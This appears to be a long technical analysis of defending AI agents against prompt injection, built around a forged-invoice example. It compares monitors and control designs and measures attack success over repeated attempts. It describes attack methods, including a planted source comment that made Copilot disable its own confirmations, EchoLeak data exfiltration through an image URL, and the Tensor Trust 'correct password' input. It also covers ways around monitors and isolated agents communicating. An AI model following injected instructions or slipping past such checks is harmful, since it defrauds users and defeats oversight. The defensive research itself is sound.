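*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) analyzes a real attack with this structure. The programming assistant GitHub Copilot, in agent mode, asked users to confirm commands before it ran them, but it could edit project files without asking, including one with a setting that turned the confirmations off. A comment planted in a source file instructed the agent to change the setting and then run a command. The company must likewise prevent its agent from changing anything the agent's limits depend on. Either the supplier list must be read-only for the agent, or the checker must keep a record of earlier calls and block payments to any account the agent has just added.

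A second design tracks where information came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents one such system, FIDES. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), FIDES attaches two labels to all data the agent processes. The integrity label records how much the data can be trusted, and the confidentiality label records how secret it is. The labels carry over to whatever the agent derives from the data, and fixed rules compare them with what each tool call requires.

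The Harlow email would get a low integrity label. If the model reads it, everything the model then proposes is also suspect, and a rule that payments need trusted inputs blocks both the change of bank details and the payment. The same rule would block every honest invoice. FIDES reduces this problem by putting the output of outside tools into variables, which the model can pass along without reading. The agent could then follow its trusted instructions to pay the bill, get Harlow's account from the company's own records, and take only the amount from the email, as a variable. The company would still need an exception, which security researchers call an endorsement, to let that one untrusted value affect a payment, perhaps only if it matches a purchase order.

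CaMeL, the third design, separates planning from reading. One model receives only the user's request and writes the plan. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and answers questions about it. An interpreter runs the plan and tracks the origin of each value. For the invoice agent, the plan might be to extract the order number and amount from the email, look up the supplier's account and pay it. The forger's request to update the records has no effect, because the planning model never receives it and the plan contains no such step.

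The content of the email can still affect the payment if the plan uses it. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked it to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message, but an attacker had added a note with a different ID to that message. CaMeL made the right plan and still gave the attacker access. The forger would succeed in the same way if the company's plan took the account number from the email. The interpreter can check where a value came from before a call, but somebody has to write the rule that account numbers may come only from the supplier list.

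The fourth design is mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that programs cannot relax. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, a mandatory access control system for agents. It labels each tool by what the tool acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is trustworthy and private. As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of how information flows among tools and agents. One of its standard rules blocks any path from an unfiltered outside source to a tool that makes changes of moderate or high sensitivity.

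The path from the inbox through the agent to the payment service matches that rule, so SEAgent blocks the $9,400 payment, but it also blocks payments for genuine invoices. The company could write a more specific rule that leaves the decision to the finance manager, who could allow the payment once, refuse it, or permanently allow the pattern. Permanently allowing the pattern might let the next forgery through. SEAgent also allows any action that matches no rule, so a sensitive tool with the wrong label may have no protection.

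### The argument that only fixed boundaries will do

Bhattarai and Vu propose an architecture that combines these ideas. It checks each action, controls the flow of labeled information, and separates the component that reads untrusted material from the one that acts. They argue that this kind of enforcement is both necessary and sufficient for secure authorization.

Bhattarai and Vu's argument that such limits are necessary begins with three abilities that are dangerous in combination: reading untrusted input, reaching privileged data, and acting on the outside world. The invoice agent has all three. However well the model is trained, some text can make it treat an attacker's words as trusted instructions, and the attacker only has to find that text. Bhattarai and Vu say that a 5% attack success rate is not reassuring when one success can expose credentials. At that rate, 2,000 forgeries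 a year would lead the company to make 100 payments, which could cost it up to $1 million.

This argument is convincing for violations that must never happen. It is weaker for others, such as paying a re-sent bill twice, because the company never asked for a guarantee against them. If the company can tolerate four duplicate payments a year, a model that makes two is good enough.

A checker outside the model is sufficient if it is correct and examines every action, because it then stops whatever the policy denies. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, so most of the difficulty is in satisfying them. Bhattarai and Vu limit the claim to authorization, and within that to tools the checker controls and channels that carry labels.

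The paper argues that better-aligned models won't make the architecture unnecessary, because even a perfectly well-meaning model can't verify who wrote the text it reads. The objection it takes most seriously is that designing the checker is too hard, since no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary series of actions is safe. It replies that the checker only has to enforce rules that people have written, and that those rules can err on the side of refusing. This is a fair answer for a company with one agent and six kinds of action, but it is less satisfying for a general-purpose assistant, whose owner can't list in advance what it will need to do.

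### Comparing an attacked agent with one that never obeys

Even with a clear policy, it can be hard to tell whether an arrangement of checks protects an agent. One traditional test, noninterference, requires that nothing an outsider observes depend on the user's private data. Useful agents fail this test, and *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's free times, as the user intended.

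Dongol's alternative is to compare the agent with a reference agent whose model reads emails as data and never obeys instructions in them. Both agents follow the same plan, fixed before either reads any untrusted content, and both work under the same monitor. A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker sends the same content, the user's private data differ, and the attacker sees different results. The agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can tell two private values apart by attacking it, some message would also let the attacker tell them apart through the reference agent. The calendar assistant passes, since a real meeting request would have obtained the same free times from the reference agent. It fails if it also holds a password reset code and a planted instruction can make it send the code, because no email can make the reference agent do so.

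This definition handles randomness by assuming the worst case, in which the attacker chooses which texts the model treats as instructions and at which steps it obeys them. A proof that holds for every such choice covers a model that obeys once in a billion readings as well as one that always obeys. The proof also covers random behavior, provided the model's decision to obey doesn't depend on the private data or on the monitor's replies.

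A fence is a monitor that permanently withdraws every tool an injected instruction could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. It is similar to Schneider's two-state monitor, which stopped all sending after a file had been read. The central result is that every plan under a fence is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of the agent's messages, if each planted instruction leads to a single tool call. Relative security compares several runs, so no monitor of one run can enforce it exactly, but the fence enforces a stricter rule that implies it. Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the whole theory of about 31,600 lines.

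A payment to a forger can harm the company without leaking anything, so the companion paper, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, defines relative integrity. Given the same trusted inputs, an attacked agent may do only what some untrusted input could make the reference agent do. Dongol applies this to an agent that a user has told to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice contains an instruction to pay Mallory a further £1,000 and the agent obeys, it violates relative integrity, because no invoice makes the reference agent pay twice. Deleting Bob's email is also a violation. Obeying an instruction to change the payee to Mallory is allowed, however, because the reference agent pays whoever the invoice names. This is a weakness in the plan, and a company that wants to count the payee change as a violation has to write a plan that takes the account from its own records.

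Across the two papers, Dongol reached these verdicts on small models of common designs:

| Design | Can an injection leak private data? | Can it cause actions outside the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw risky tools at the first untrusted read | no | no |
| Withdraw them after the agent has read both the email and the secret | yes | yes |
| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | yes | yes |
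| Allow only listed arguments | no, for the two attacks modeled | yes |
| Separate planner and reader, without labels | yes | no |
| Separate planner and reader, with labels on private data | no, unless the attacker sees refused requests | no |
| User approves the next use of a tool | yes | yes |
| User approves the exact call | no, except through timing | no |

The two approval rows matter for the finance manager. If the manager's click permits whatever payment comes next, a planted instruction can cause the agent to use that permission on a different payment before it makes the one the manager intended. The manager should approve a specific account and amount.

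Dongol also modeled a banking task from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks and attacks for testing agents. In this task, a bill contains an instruction to send the attacker money as well. A fence blocks that transfer but also stops the agent from paying the bill. Restricting payments to the user's known billers blocks the transfer and still lets the agent pay the bill, but it doesn't stop an injection that makes the agent pay a known biller twice.

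These proofs don't apply to the invoice agent as the company built it. Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no fixed plan and therefore no reference agent. The company would first have to adopt a design in which the agent makes its plan before it starts reading. It would also have to check separately that the agent still does its job, since a monitor that denies everything is secure relative to the reference agent.

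### Permitted actions and decisions left to the model

A forger with access to Harlow's real mailbox could send a false bill that asks for payment to Harlow's usual account, and a dishonest supplier could overcharge. In both cases, the agent would take only permitted actions. Bhattarai and Vu accept that their guarantee doesn't cover such cases, but the company can reduce the problem by moving decisions from the model into code.

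Dongol illustrates the benefit with recorded attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protect an account by giving a language model a secret access code and telling it to admit anyone who enters the code. A single input, the words "correct password" in square brackets, opened 43 accounts that used 36 different codes. Dongol picked these accounts as examples, so they don't show how often the attack works. If ordinary software compares the input with the access code, the attack fails completely. The company could likewise use software to check each bill's supplier, order number and amount against its open orders. The model would then handle only the questions that need judgment, such as whether the hours on a bill are plausible, and for those the company would still have to rely on safeguards that sometimes fail.

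### Who writes the rules

A deterministic checker can enforce a bad policy perfectly. This is a risk for several systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey that use a language model to write the policy from a task description or an organization's documents. SEAgent has a similar weakness, since Ji and colleagues had a model propose labels for their tools, which people then corrected. Dantas and colleagues found that models mistranslated most plain-language requirements, which suggests that these corrections are important.

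Still, having a model write a policy is safer than having it judge each action, because it can write the policy from trusted text alone, before any attacker's email arrives, and a person can read the policy. One system in the survey, Progent, also requires approval before a policy becomes more permissive. The invoice company hardly needs a model for this, since its tasks are all alike and one handwritten policy can last for years. An assistant that gets a different request every hour needs a new policy each time, and few users will read them all.

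### Rules that the interface cannot express

Schneider observed in 2000 that an operating system's files and processes are crude terms for specifying what a program needs. Permissions for agents are often similarly crude. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, a contact at a partner organization. The policy records this limit correctly, but the agent's credential only grants permission to send mail. The mail service would accept this credential and deliver the summary to anyone.

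Their remedy is to accept a translation only if the policy permits everything that the credentials and checks would actually allow, described in the policy's terms. In the example, the credentials and checks allow mail to someone other than Alice, which the policy forbids, so the translation fails. The condition is easiest to meet with narrow tools. If the invoice agent works through the bank's website in a browser, the monitor has to infer which clicks and web requests amount to a payment. If the company gives the agent a single tool that takes an order number and looks up the account itself, the monitor has little to infer. The company must repeat the check when a tool changes, because a tool can begin forwarding data to another service while its name and inputs stay the same.

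### What the limits cost

The measured loss of usefulness varies widely by design and task. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss on AgentDojo as comparatively modest for the security it adds. Ji and colleagues reported that attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. They measured usefulness on other tasks, so the AgentDojo result doesn't measure how many legitimate bills SEAgent would have let through.

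On one of those other sets, API-Bank, the unprotected agent made 72.97% of its tool calls correctly and SEAgent made 68.29%. This overall drop is within Bhattarai and Vu's target of losing less than 10% of task success. But accuracy fell from 74.39% to 50.00% on tasks that needed two tools, while it rose on tasks that needed three or more. In a second version of the test, SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks, both because the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove these false alarms but also give attackers a way in, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

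Sending doubtful cases to a person is often better than blocking or trusting them. If the company receives 200 invoices a day and 1% name a supplier who isn't on the list, requiring the finance manager's approval to pay unlisted accounts adds two decisions a day. Sending the manager every invoice would add 200, and the agent would save little work.

### Paths around the monitor

All these guarantees depend on every action passing through the monitor, and designers can overlook a path because it doesn't look like an action. In an attack called EchoLeak, which Dongol also models, an email caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to include an image in its answer, with the user's private data written into the image's web address. The user's software fetched the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker. Ji and colleagues also found a gap in IsolateGPT, a system that confines each tool to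 its own compartment. It used extra compartments for intermediate steps without properly checking their permissions, and a planted instruction in one of them opened a simulated front door. In August 2026, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another.

The usual response is to add enforcement at a lower level, where there are fewer ways to bypass it. Zhou and Zhang describe one system that intercepts all of a browser's web requests and another that confines the programs that provide an agent's tools. Controls at that level can't easily distinguish a payment from any other web request, so they work best as an outer layer around more specific checks. The company could run the agent on a machine that can connect only to the model, the mail reader and the payment checker, then test that connections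 from that machine to other addresses fail.

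## Measuring attacks that can be tried again and again

A forger whose first email fails can send another. For violations that no hard limit prevents, the company therefore needs to know how often an attack succeeds within a given number of attempts. The success rate of a single attempt predicts this poorly.

The usual measure is the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of attack goals that an attacker achieves at least once within N attempts. A goal is a specific action the attacker wants the agent to take, such as paying a $9,400 bill into a new account. A test normally includes dozens of goals.

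### Why one average rate is not enough

If each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p, then all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N, the formula used earlier to calculate the forger's 63% chance of success within 200 emails.

The formula overestimates how often repeated attacks succeed against Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in 2025. The error is small for ten attempts but large for 100. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers using strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, they would have succeeded about 38% of the time with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

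The formula uses a single p, but 4.7% is an average over goals of different difficulty. Suppose a forger has ten goals, and the attack succeeds on 5% of attempts for one goal and never for the other nine. The average is 1 in 200, so the formula again predicts 63% within 200 attempts. In fact the forger will almost certainly reach the one weak goal and none of the others, which makes ASR@200 10%. Applied to the average, the formula also understates the risk to the weak goal, giving less than a 10% chance of success within 20 attempts when the actual chance is 64%.

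Real tests of Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic reported in the model's system card in July 2026, show the same pattern. The table covers three of these tests without extra safeguards, and the last column applies the formula to the average rate.

| Setting | Successful attempts | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken at least once | Prediction if all scenarios were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 200 | 13 of 40 (33%) | 67% |
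| Computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 1 of 14 (7%) | 66% |
| Browser use | 3.70% | 10 | 11 of 129 (9%) | 31% |

In the computer-use test, about 15 of 200 attack attempts worked in one scenario, and all 200 failed in each of the other 13.

If the attempts at each goal are independent, applying the formula to the average success rate across goals gives an upper limit on ASR@N. This is because the chance that all N attempts fail is a convex function of p, so its average over several goals is never lower than its value at the average p. Attackers who learn between attempts can exceed this limit, as they did in *Adaptive Adversaries*.

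### How success grows with the number of attempts

Much of the research on ASR@N concerns jailbreaking, in which a user tries to make a chat model answer a harmful request that its developer trained it to refuse. The same mathematics applies to forged invoices, but the reported success rates don't, because a jailbreaker writes to the model directly and can often try thousands of times.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes et al., December 2024) reported that the negative logarithm of ASR@N, the share of requests broken within N attempts, fell roughly as a × N^(−b), where a and b depended on the model and on whether the request was text, image or audio. When ASR@N is close to 100%, its negative logarithm nearly equals the share of requests not yet broken. That share therefore follows a power law, in which every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies it by the same factor, about 0.4 when b =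 0.4.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) pointed out why this was puzzling. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially and therefore much faster than a power law. In the data from Hughes and colleagues on 159 harmful requests, the paper found that each request did follow an exponential, but for most models the average over all the requests followed a power law.

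The hardest requests explain the difference. After N attempts, an attacker has probably succeeded on most requests whose per-attempt success probability p is well above 1/N and on few whose p is well below it. The share on which the attacker still hasn't succeeded is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/N. If that share shrinks in proportion to (1/N)^b, the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b, even though the failure rate on each request falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law appears only when the values of p near zero are distributed this way. One model, Llama 3 8B, didn't follow the power law, and its success rate rose faster. Attackers had succeeded on every request within the budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average down.

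Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this explanation into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that the success probabilities of different goals follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. For large N, this gives

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α),

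where C is a constant that depends on α and β. A tester makes n attempts at each goal, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The tester has then also measured ASR@n. Dividing the formula for N by the same formula for n removes C and leaves what the paper calls the anchored estimate:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose the invoice company tests 50 goals with 100 emails each. The emails achieve 30 of the goals at least once, so ASR@100 is 60%, and the fitted α is 0.4. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts multiplies the 40% of goals not yet achieved by (100/1,000)^0.4, or about 0.4, which leaves 16%. ASR@1,000 is therefore about 84%. If the company thinks α could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, the forecast ranges from 80% to 87%. If all the goals were equally hard, an ASR@100 of 60% would imply an ASR@1,000 of more than 99.9%.

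The formula can also be used to calculate how many attempts an attacker needs. A forger would need about 18,000 attempts to reach 95% of these goals. A smaller α means slower growth and therefore more attempts, although one passage in the paper states the reverse.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests in 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two automated graders. For each combination, they predicted ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts per request and compared the prediction with the measured rate. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average and by 6 points in the worst case.

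A simpler method, which estimates p separately for each request and then computes 1 − (1 − p)^N, was off by 12.04 points on average. If a request never succeeds in 100 attempts, this method estimates p as zero and predicts that the request will never succeed, no matter how many attempts are made. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the measured rate was 75.2%, while SABER predicted 74.3% and the simpler method 63.4%.

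The experiments also showed that the ranking of attacks can change with repeated attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the 15th. A company that ranks threats by their single-attempt success rates could therefore prepare for the wrong one.

SABER doesn't need a large test. When Feng and colleagues used 40 of the requests instead of all 159, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points. But α applies to one combination of attack, model, grader and set of goals, so the company can't take it from a study of chat models and has to measure it by sending test emails to its own agent.

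A tester who can make at least N attempts at every goal can calculate ASR@N from the number of successes, much as DUMA-Bench does for repeated successes, and doesn't need a forecast. If 3 of 100 attempts at a goal succeeded, then 10 attempts drawn at random from the 100 would include at least one success about 27% of the time. Averaging this figure over the goals gives ASR@10.

### Whether the exponent stays fixed

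*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. The paper borrows a model from the physics of glass, in which each request has a barrier that an attempt must cross to succeed. The chance of crossing falls exponentially with the barrier's height. If the heights follow roughly a bell curve, extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law requires, and the exponent keeps rising as N grows. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of leveling off.

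Biroli fitted both models to data from up to 100 attempts and used them to predict the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 attempts. On two Qwen language models, the barrier model's predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while those from SABER's Beta distribution were off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. On the smaller Qwen model, both methods did equally well up to about 300 attempts, so the choice between them matters mainly for long extrapolations.

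If Biroli is right, a forecast with a fixed α will be too low. SABER's own results are some evidence for this, since its predictions for 1,000 attempts were below the measured rate in 9 of the 12 combinations and above it in only two. The invoice company should probably treat its 84% as a low estimate.

The evidence for the barrier model comes from five small open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, Biroli added noise to numbers inside the model, which a forger who can only send email couldn't do. A check that changed the text itself supported the same structure.

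Biroli also distinguishes between rewording an attack and running the same wording again. In the barrier model, repeating one wording helps an attacker as much as trying new wordings, but only while the number of runs stays well below a threshold. The fitted thresholds ranged from about 2 to 15 runs. A test report should therefore give the number of wordings and the number of runs per wording separately.

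Both models assume that an attacker has a nonzero chance of reaching each goal. A hard limit can make that chance exactly zero, and the published figures for Opus 4.5 are compatible with some goals being unreachable. The table compares these figures with three explanations. The table's Beta distribution has α = 0.4 and a mean of 4.7%, which is the observed average.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
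|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported for Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% | not reported |
| Every goal falls 4.7% of the time | 4.7% | 38% | 99% | 100% |
| Beta distribution | 4.7% | 28% | 65% | 86% |
| 63% of goals fall 7.5% of the time, the rest never | 4.7% | 34% | 63% | 63% |

The last explanation fits best, but three numbers are far too few to establish it. The difference between 63% and 86% is large for someone deciding whether to worry about a patient attacker, and only a longer test or a look at the individual goals could settle the question. The company can do part of this without testing. It should leave any goal that a hard limit blocks completely out of ASR@N, because including it makes the agent look better at resisting the attacks that remain possible.

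### What the grader counts as a success

Every ASR also depends on who or what decides which attempts succeeded. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests, and graded the responses in three ways. The simplest grader counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second was a trained classifier, and the third was a language model that judged whether the response was specific and convincing.

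One attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests according to the first grader, which ranked it first of the eight attacks, but on only 2.7% according to the third, which ranked it last. The researchers looked at 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 merely restated the request, without refusing or giving the attacker anything useful. Another attack scored zero with the classifier and 37.3% with the language model, so neither of those graders was always stricter.

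The number of attempts could also reverse a ranking. On one model, an attack that got a single response per request succeeded 32% of the time, and another that could draw up to 25 succeeded 64% of the time. When both could draw up to five, the first attack's success rate rose to 66% and the second's fell to 16%. The experiment doesn't show how much of this was due to the number of attempts, because the researchers had also cut the second attack from five separate searches to one.

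Nguyen and colleagues then sent Llama 2 each of the same harmful requests 100 times without any attack. With one response per request, the success rate had been 0% by all three grading methods. Within 100 responses, it rose to 100% as measured by refusal phrases, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the language model. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated about 42%. Part of the increase comes from a real weakness that didn't show up with one response per request, and part is grading error.

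Grading errors add up over repeated attempts, just as successes do. If a grader wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless responses as successes, then over 100 attempts per goal it will mark 39% of goals as broken even when every response was harmless. Errors can be much more common than that. Biroli had people check a sample of responses without knowing how the automated graders had marked them. They agreed with only 14% of the responses one grader had marked as successes, and 79% of those another had.

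The invoice company has an easier job because it can run its tests with a dummy payment service and check whether money went to the wrong account, which leaves little to interpret. It would need a judge for padded consulting bills, but the testers can decide in advance which of those bills are false.

### Rates from developers' own tests

Developers have begun to publish success rates for repeated attacks on agents, and the rates vary widely. VentureBeat reported two very different results from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model used a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Both results are for the model without extra safeguards, which lowered the success rate in the graphical interface.

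Opus 5 did much better on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with developers and with government institutes in Britain and the United States. The benchmark consisted of 1,130 attacks that worked in a public competition and tended to work on more than one model. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15.

The later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 used an enlarged version of the benchmark, with 1,804 attacks. Against Opus 5, 0.4% of single attempts succeeded, as did 4.8% of attackers given 15 attempts, about twice the earlier rates. The rates for Fable 5.1 were 0.1% and 1.0%. These results aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because filters now passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as they would for ordinary users. Still, a success rate depends on the attacks as well as the model, so it can rise as attacks improve even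 if the model stays the same.

The coding tests show how much a better attacker can matter. Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that trains on 40 scenarios and then gets 200 attempts at each of them. These are the results for Opus 5, without extra safeguards:

| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| Shade, July 2026 card | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Shade, Fable 5.1 card | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
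| Stronger Shade, Fable 5.1 card | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |

In the second test, the older model answered 57% of the requests that received a valid response, which may explain much of the rise from 0.56%. The stronger attacker had also trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic considers this test highly permissive because the attacker practiced on the same scenarios it later attacked, which a forger couldn't do against a company that keeps its setup secret. Even so, a company that read only the July card might have concluded that Opus 5 was nearly immune in coding tasks.

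The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1. Every success came from a response by Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter may have sent the most dangerous requests to Opus 4.8, so these results don't prove that Fable 5.1 resists the attacks better. Customers who buy access to Fable 5.1 get both models, so the combined rate is the relevant one for them.

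### A public competition

Developers choose their own tests, so results from outsiders are a useful check. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that Gray Swan ran with a $40,000 prize pool. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents built on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The website hid the models' names so participants couldn't pick a target by reputation.

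Each of the 41 scenarios gave the agent an ordinary task, such as sorting email or fixing a program, and let the attacker control part of one item the agent would read. The attacker could see the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action to aim for. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken that action. A language model also checked whether the agent's final answer hid that action from the user. An attack succeeded only if it passed every check that applied.

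Each of the 13 models was vulnerable to some attacks. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and in 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. Opus 4.5 looks less secure when measured by the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. Attackers broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results, and they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

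Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady rate for every model. The rate would have fallen if attackers had been running out of ideas, which suggests that 12,000 attempts were not enough to exhaust the ways of attacking even the most resistant model. These results are an imperfect measure of ASR@N, because participants could choose where to spend their effort and reuse what had worked, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results.

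Gray Swan also reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, while attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest ones. Attackers therefore have reason to develop attacks against a strong model, since these will probably also work at companies that use weaker ones. As expected of stochastic agents, an attack didn't always work a second time even on the model it had originally beaten.

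Dziemian and colleagues consider their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers rarely see so much of the agent's conversation. But for the invoice company, the scoring makes the rates too low, because an attack that made the agent do harm usually counted as a failure if it left a clue in the agent's final answer. A forger who has already received the money may not care about the clue. The more resistant models, including Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of cases, which is closer to the rate the company needs than 0.5% is.

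### Reading a published rate

Before the company uses anyone's figure in its threat model, it should find the answers to five questions.

- How many attempts did the attacker have at each goal? In the Opus 5 card, attackers with one attempt beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, and attackers with 15 attempts beat it 20.0% of the time. The company should look for the number closest to what its own attacker can afford, which is hundreds of emails for a stranger and perhaps a few for an intruder in a supplier's mailbox.

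- Did the attacker adapt to this particular model? Anthropic described its browser test in July as adaptive. The Fable 5.1 card explains that in the newer version, testers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then used them on later models. Such a test can miss attacks that work only on the newer model. The opposite problem arises when a benchmark draws on a competition in which the model was itself a target, because some of the attacks are then tailored to it.

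- What was the agent doing, and which model answered? With 15 attempts, attackers beat Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a graphical interface, in 0.3% when it wrote code and in none when it called tools. An invoice agent that clicks through a bank's website is closest to the first case, and one that calls a payment service is closest to the last.

- Who decided what counted as a success, and how often was that judge wrong? A check on the agent's actions is usually more reliable than a judgment of its words. Nguyen and colleagues recommend comparing automated graders with independent human labels. They also recommend sending the original requests, without an attack, as many times as the attacked ones, to find out how much of the success comes from repetition alone.

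- What is the percentage a share of? Anthropic reported a rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 in a browser test against an attacker that combined many techniques. That is a share of between 2,200 and 3,200 attempts, and it doesn't reveal how many of the test environments the attacker eventually broke. In Gray Swan's competition, participants chose which of their attempts to submit for judging, so the same 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of submissions.

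## Adding safeguards that sometimes fail

A payment passes every hard limit the company has set if it goes to an approved supplier's usual account, is under the payment limit and has a valid order behind it, even if nobody worked the hours on the bill. To catch such a payment, the company needs safeguards, which stop some violations and miss others. A filter might scan incoming emails for signs of fraud, a judging model might review the agent's proposed actions, and the finance manager might approve some payments by hand.

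An accurate safeguard can still let an attack through after relatively few attempts. If a check stops 99% of forged emails and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 forgeries gets past it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The company loses money only if that email also fools the agent, so the risk depends on how often the check and the agent fail on the same email.

### When miss rates can be multiplied

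Suppose that forged emails fool the agent 0.2% of the time, and the company adds a filter that stops 95% of forged emails. The new success rate is

P(agent fooled) × P(filter misses the email, given that it would fool the agent).

If the filter misses 5% of the emails that would fool the agent, just as it misses 5% of all forgeries, the success rate falls to 0.2% × 5%, or 0.01%. But if the filter stops only half of the emails that would fool the agent, the success rate is 0.1%, ten times as high. Both cases are compatible with a filter that stops 95% of forgeries:

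| | Independent misses | Overlapping misses |
|---|---|---|
| Forged emails tested | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Emails the filter misses | 500 | 500 |
| Emails that would fool the agent | 20 | 20 |
| Emails that get past both | 1 | 10 |
| Expected wrong payments from 2,000 forgeries a year | 0.2 | 2 |

Without the filter, the company would expect four wrong payments a year. In the worst case, all 20 dangerous emails are among the 500 that the filter misses, and the filter prevents no losses.

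When the filter and the agent are both language models reading the same text, they are likely to miss some of the same emails. Much of the 95% that the filter catches may be clumsy forgeries that the agent would have rejected anyway, while a forgery that reads like ordinary business mail may get past both. The overlap in what they miss can also be smaller than chance would produce, for example if the emails that manipulate the agent best are full of commands that a filter easily recognizes.

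A check is less likely to fail on the same emails as the agent if it relies on different information. A finance manager who reviews a change of bank details by reading the forged email may find it as convincing as the agent did. Phoning the supplier on a number already on file is a check that doesn't depend on the email.

### Measuring the conditional miss rate

The company can measure how much a filter adds by sending the same set of attacks to its agent with the filter off and then on. Dividing the success rate with the filter by the rate without it gives the conditional miss rate, the share of otherwise successful attacks that still succeed.

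If the filter only blocks or passes emails, the company doesn't need to rerun the agent with the filter on. It can run the agent without the filter, save a copy of an email each time it causes a wrong payment, and test the filter on the saved copies. An email that caused five wrong payments should count five times, since a stochastic agent will obey some emails more often than others. This shortcut doesn't work if the filter changes how the agent behaves. For instance, the classifiers in Anthropic's browser extension adjust the model's behavior when they detect an attack, so only a full rerun measures their effect.

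Either method needs many attacks. With a success rate of 0.2%, the company would have to send about 10,000 test emails to collect 20 successes. If the filter then missed 10 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for its conditional miss rate would run from 27% to 73%. Starting from attacks that have already worked on similar agents gives more successes, but the result applies only to attacks of that kind.

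If the company uses several safeguards, it should test each one on the attacks that got past all the earlier ones. Suppose the manager approves 10% of forgeries in general, but 60% of those that have fooled both the filter and the agent. The final success rate is 0.2% × 50% × 60%, or 0.06%. Multiplying the three general rates (0.2%, 5% and 10%) would give 0.001%, which is 60 times too low.

### Published rates with and without safeguards

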